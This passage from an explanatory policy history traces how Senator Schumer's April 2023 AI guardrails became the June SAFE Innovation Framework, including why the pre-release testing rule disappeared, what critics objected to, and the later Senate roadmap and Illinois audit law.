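On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked for regulation. He proposed a national or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences, according to an Associated Press story published by Fox News, *Top Senate official warns Congress to 'move quickly' on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023). Such a licence would have supplied the passing standard that Schumer's testing rule lacked. Schumer did not take up the idea in his June speech.

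The next day Schumer held the first meeting of what became the AI working group, with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. All three had agreed to join before Altman testified, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The four then met or spoke almost weekly.

Heinrich, an engineer, had co-founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. Rounds was the top Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, and Young had been the chief Republican negotiator on the semiconductor law. But none of them chaired a committee, and committees would have to write most of any bill. Rounds, who seemed aware of this, told Axios that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" and suggested a wide-ranging bill like the annual defence authorisation act, to which many senators could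 contribute.

Schumer reported on the meeting to the Senate on 18 May. He said the group wanted to move fast and work across party lines, with the semiconductor law as a model, but he warned against moving "so fast that we do flawed legislation". In the full speech, printed in the *Congressional Record*, he again left out the guardrails and outside testing. News stories published that day, including an NPR report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, still described both as part of his plan. The reporters may have been relying on the April release.

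### Briefings for senators

On 6 June the working group invited all senators to three private briefings. In their letter, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) set a question for each:

- where AI stood at the time;
- where its frontier was and how the United States could keep its lead;
- how the American military and intelligence agencies used AI, and what they knew about its use by adversaries.

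These were the first briefings on AI for the whole Senate, and the third was classified, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*. None of the three questions was about regulation. The letter implies that senators needed to learn about AI before they could judge a bill, which was probably right, since many had told reporters much the same in April.

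The first briefing took place on 13 June, and afterwards Schumer spoke of "urgency and humility". In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*, he told colleagues that even top developers lacked "a firm grip" on how their technology worked, and he called explainability a "cutting-edge technological research question". When his office listed How among the guardrails in April, it did not suggest that explaining an AI system's answers might be difficult.

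In the week before the June speech, Schumer also asked the committee chairs, whom he had left out in April, to work with their senior Republican members to identify areas for legislation. The chairs included Cantwell, who had been noncommittal about his plan.

### The speech of 21 June

Schumer presented the SAFE Innovation Framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national security think tank in Washington. He described it as a proposal in two parts, a framework for action and a new process for turning it into law. The process was a series of AI Insight Forums in the autumn, where developers, scientists, workers, advocates and sceptics would debate one subject at a time in front of senators. Committees would still write the bills, but he argued that ordinary hearings, with each member asking questions for five minutes, were too slow for AI.

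Schumer said that the framework followed months of talks with "over a hundred" developers, executives, researchers, workforce experts and advocates. In the discussion afterwards, he gave the number as "probably more than 100 different groups of people", according to the CSIS (2023) transcript. He had said "close to 100" in early May and again on 18 May, when one NPR story reported "dozens" and another at least 100. These rough counts suggest that much of the consultation had already taken place by early May, though he may just have been repeating a round number.

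When asked how he had developed the SAFE framework, Schumer said his team had talked to experts "instead of just plunging in with any preconceived ideas". He did not mention the April framework in that answer or in the speech. However, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) described the June objectives to its clients as the latest development in an effort "centered on" the four April guardrails.

The written version is a single page, which the Senate Democrats posted. It has five objectives:

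- Security: protect national security, find out how adversaries use AI, and protect workers by reducing and responding to job loss.
- Accountability: support responsible systems that address misinformation and bias, deal with creators' copyright concerns, protect intellectual property and address liability.
- Foundations: require AI systems to align with democratic values, protect elections, promote AI's benefits while avoiding harm, and stop the Chinese government from writing the rules.
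- Explain: determine what information the government needs from companies that develop or deploy AI, and what the public needs to know about "an AI system, data, or content".
- Innovation: support American innovation in AI, including innovation in security, transparency and accountability.

Like the April release, the SAFE Innovation Framework was not a bill. Jalonick reported that Schumer outlined key goals for the legislation but gave no details. Schumer set no deadline but said "months would be the proper timeline".

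### What changed between April and June

The April column below combines the Senate Democrats' release with the guardrail definitions that Axios reported and Arnold & Porter repeated. The June column draws on the page and the speech.

| Subject | April framework | SAFE Innovation Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pre-release testing | Companies must let outside experts test a system before a release or update, and give users the results | Absent from the page; in the speech, a passing reference to guardrails on how AI is "audited" |
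| Who | Companies identify who trained the algorithm and its intended audience | An open question under Explain: what do the government and the public need to know? |
| Where | Companies disclose the source of the data | Part of the same open question |
| How | Companies explain how the system arrives at its responses | Explainability: in the speech, companies must help users understand an answer, but need not reveal their algorithms |
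| Protect | Systems align with American values | Foundations: systems align with democratic values |
| Jobs | Absent | Security |
| Copyright and liability | Absent | Accountability |
| Elections | Absent | Foundations |
| Innovation | Something that the guardrails should not stifle | A separate objective, and the "North Star" of the speech |

Schumer's June framework covered more subjects than the April one but asked less of companies. It dropped the testing rule, and the June page uses the word "require" only once, for alignment with democratic values. That requirement is no clearer about how a company would comply than "American values" was in April. Most of the other objectives begin with verbs such as "support" and "determine". A company could have guessed from the April guardrails Who and Where what it would have to publish, but the June objective Explain left Congress to decide whether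 companies would have to publish anything.

The new subjects drew in people who had little reason to care about the April version. The April release did not mention workers, and in early May Schumer listed his aims as American ingenuity, innovation, national security and responsible development. The June page has nearly the same list but adds "protects and supports our workforce". Schumer had been meeting workforce experts, so the consultation may well have led to this change, although he did not say so.

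Schumer was firmer about explanations in the speech than in writing. He told the CSIS audience that "we do need to require companies to develop a system" through which users could understand, in simple terms, why an AI system chose one answer over another and where the answer came from. The April release had left unclear whether a general account of how chatbots work would be enough, but the speech called for explanations of specific answers, which developers still cannot reliably provide. Schumer acknowledged the difficulty, calling it "perhaps the greatest challenge we face on AI", and left the solution to the "ingenuity of the experts and companies".

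Schumer also warned against forcing companies to reveal their intellectual property, which he said would stifle innovation and help adversaries. The average person, he said, did not need to know the inner workings of an algorithm. That warning was about algorithms, so it could have left room for a duty to disclose the sources of training data. But in the June speech he used "where" to mean the origin of a particular answer, rather than the data that went into a system, as he had in April.

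### Why the testing rule disappeared

Neither Schumer nor his office appears to have explained why the testing rule was missing in June, so any explanation is an inference. It could have dropped out at almost any time after 13 April, since he did not mention it in either of his May speeches.

The most likely reason is that Schumer was about to invite experts to debate what the law should contain, and a firm rule would have settled one of the main questions before they arrived. His list of forum topics in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* includes "use-cases & risk management" and "guarding against doomsday scenarios", and testing would have fitted under either. Who and Where became open questions at the same time, which also supports this reading, because Schumer would have had no reason to loosen the disclosure duties too if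 he had turned against testing in particular.

Politics may have played a part. Schumer now had two Republican partners, and one of them, Rounds, had warned in April against falling behind countries that would not slow down. However, Schumer stressed that this was "my framework", and neither Republican is on record as objecting to outside testing. Company lobbying may also have played a part, since Schumer met many executives, but the best-known of them, Altman, had publicly asked for licences, which would have been stricter than the testing rule.

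### Objections to the June version

Several critics thought Schumer had exaggerated how new the problem was. He had said Congress was "starting from scratch" and that without guardrails the country risked a "total free-for-all". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, replied that many federal agencies, including those for consumer protection, medicines and road safety, already had powers over AI systems. Courts could also apply the law on defective products and negligence.

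Just Security's *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics*, which Tech Policy Press' article of the same title (2023) dates to 28 June, made a similar point, but it wanted more enforcement, whereas R Street feared too much regulation. It recommended applying existing consumer protection, competition and privacy laws to AI companies, giving the Federal Trade Commission more money and technical staff, and building on bills that members of Congress had already written. The article noted that the framework does not contain the word "privacy", and Schumer had reportedly refused to hold a floor vote in 2022 on the main privacy bill, which Cantwell had blocked.

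Haverford College's *The Senate doesn't need to start from scratch on AI legislation* also disputed the "scratch" remark and called the framework "light on rights-based protections for Americans".

Schumer partly answered these objections. He planned a forum on privacy and liability, and he argued that companies might not adopt guardrails "if their competitors won't be forced to do so". That is a good argument for binding rules, but existing laws also bind competitors, so it would justify a new law only where existing ones have gaps. Schumer did not name any such gaps in the speech.

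R Street objected more specifically to explainability. It agreed that some transparency is sensible, but argued that no algorithm can be made perfectly explainable and that requiring this before launch would cause delays and heavy costs. Schumer had asked only for simple reasons that an ordinary user could follow, and he had ruled out exposing the algorithms. This answers the objection as R Street worded it, but doesn't solve the underlying problem that a chatbot's simple reasons can be false.

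R Street also doubted that a comprehensive bill could pass. Each subject added to a bill creates more of what R Street called "veto points", which are legislators and interest groups who can block the bill or attach their own demands. Its example was a law on driverless cars, which Congress had worked on for years with support from both parties but had not passed, largely because truck drivers and trial lawyers opposed it. R Street reasoned that if Congress could not pass a law on one use of AI, a law on all of them would be even harder to pass. It recommended separate bills on matters such as AI in nuclear launch systems and the disclosure of AI-generated political advertising.

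Schumer conceded much of this in advance. He said in the speech that success was "not guaranteed" and that it might be "exceedingly difficult for legislation to tackle every single issue", but that Congress should pursue whatever partial solutions it could agree on. His counterexample to R Street would have been the semiconductor law, a broad bill that passed, though it mostly provided support. The June framework had added jobs, copyright, liability and elections to the April outline, and each of these issues has well-organised interests on both sides.

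The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, was friendlier. On the day of the speech, its analyst Hodan Omaar complained only that Schumer had no plan to get businesses and government to use AI more widely, in *Senator Schumer's Framework for AI Should Include Policies for Adoption* (2023). Her longer commentary the same week, *Senator Schumer's Proposal for AI Legislation Is on the Right Track*, praised the forums as a wise alternative to hearings but warned that haste could "cement flawed legislation" that would be harder to fix than the problems it addressed. She also thought Congress should help workers who lose jobs to automation instead of trying to prevent every loss.

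Omaar's warning about haste fits Schumer's language in April better than his plan in June. By June he had refused to set a deadline, put briefings and forums ahead of any bill, and criticised other countries' proposals for AI rules as "quite quick". But he was still promising "years of work in a matter of months", so Omaar had some reason to worry.

Just Security was more concerned about who would attend the forums. It noted that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had publicly welcomed regulation of social media while the company's lobbyists worked against it, and it urged Schumer to be especially wary of advice from big technology companies. Schumer had promised to invite sceptics, workers and advocates as well. But Bloomberg Government reported in September that the expected guests at the first forum included Zuckerberg, Musk and Bill Gates.

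### Forums, a roadmap and state laws

The working group held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts in autumn 2023 (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). On 15 May 2024, the four senators published a 31-page policy roadmap, which was also not a bill. In it, they encouraged standard practices for testing AI models for risk (Architecture & Governance, *Senate Artificial Intelligence Working Group Releases Landmark Policy Roadmap*). IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document and a request for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation.

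By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Illinois enacted a requirement for outside review when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin in 2028, and the AI safety laws in California and New York do not require them.

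Schumer wanted experts to test each product before its release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors under the Illinois law will instead check whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. Illinois legislators took much of the law from California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster. There is no evidence that they drew on Schumer's proposal.
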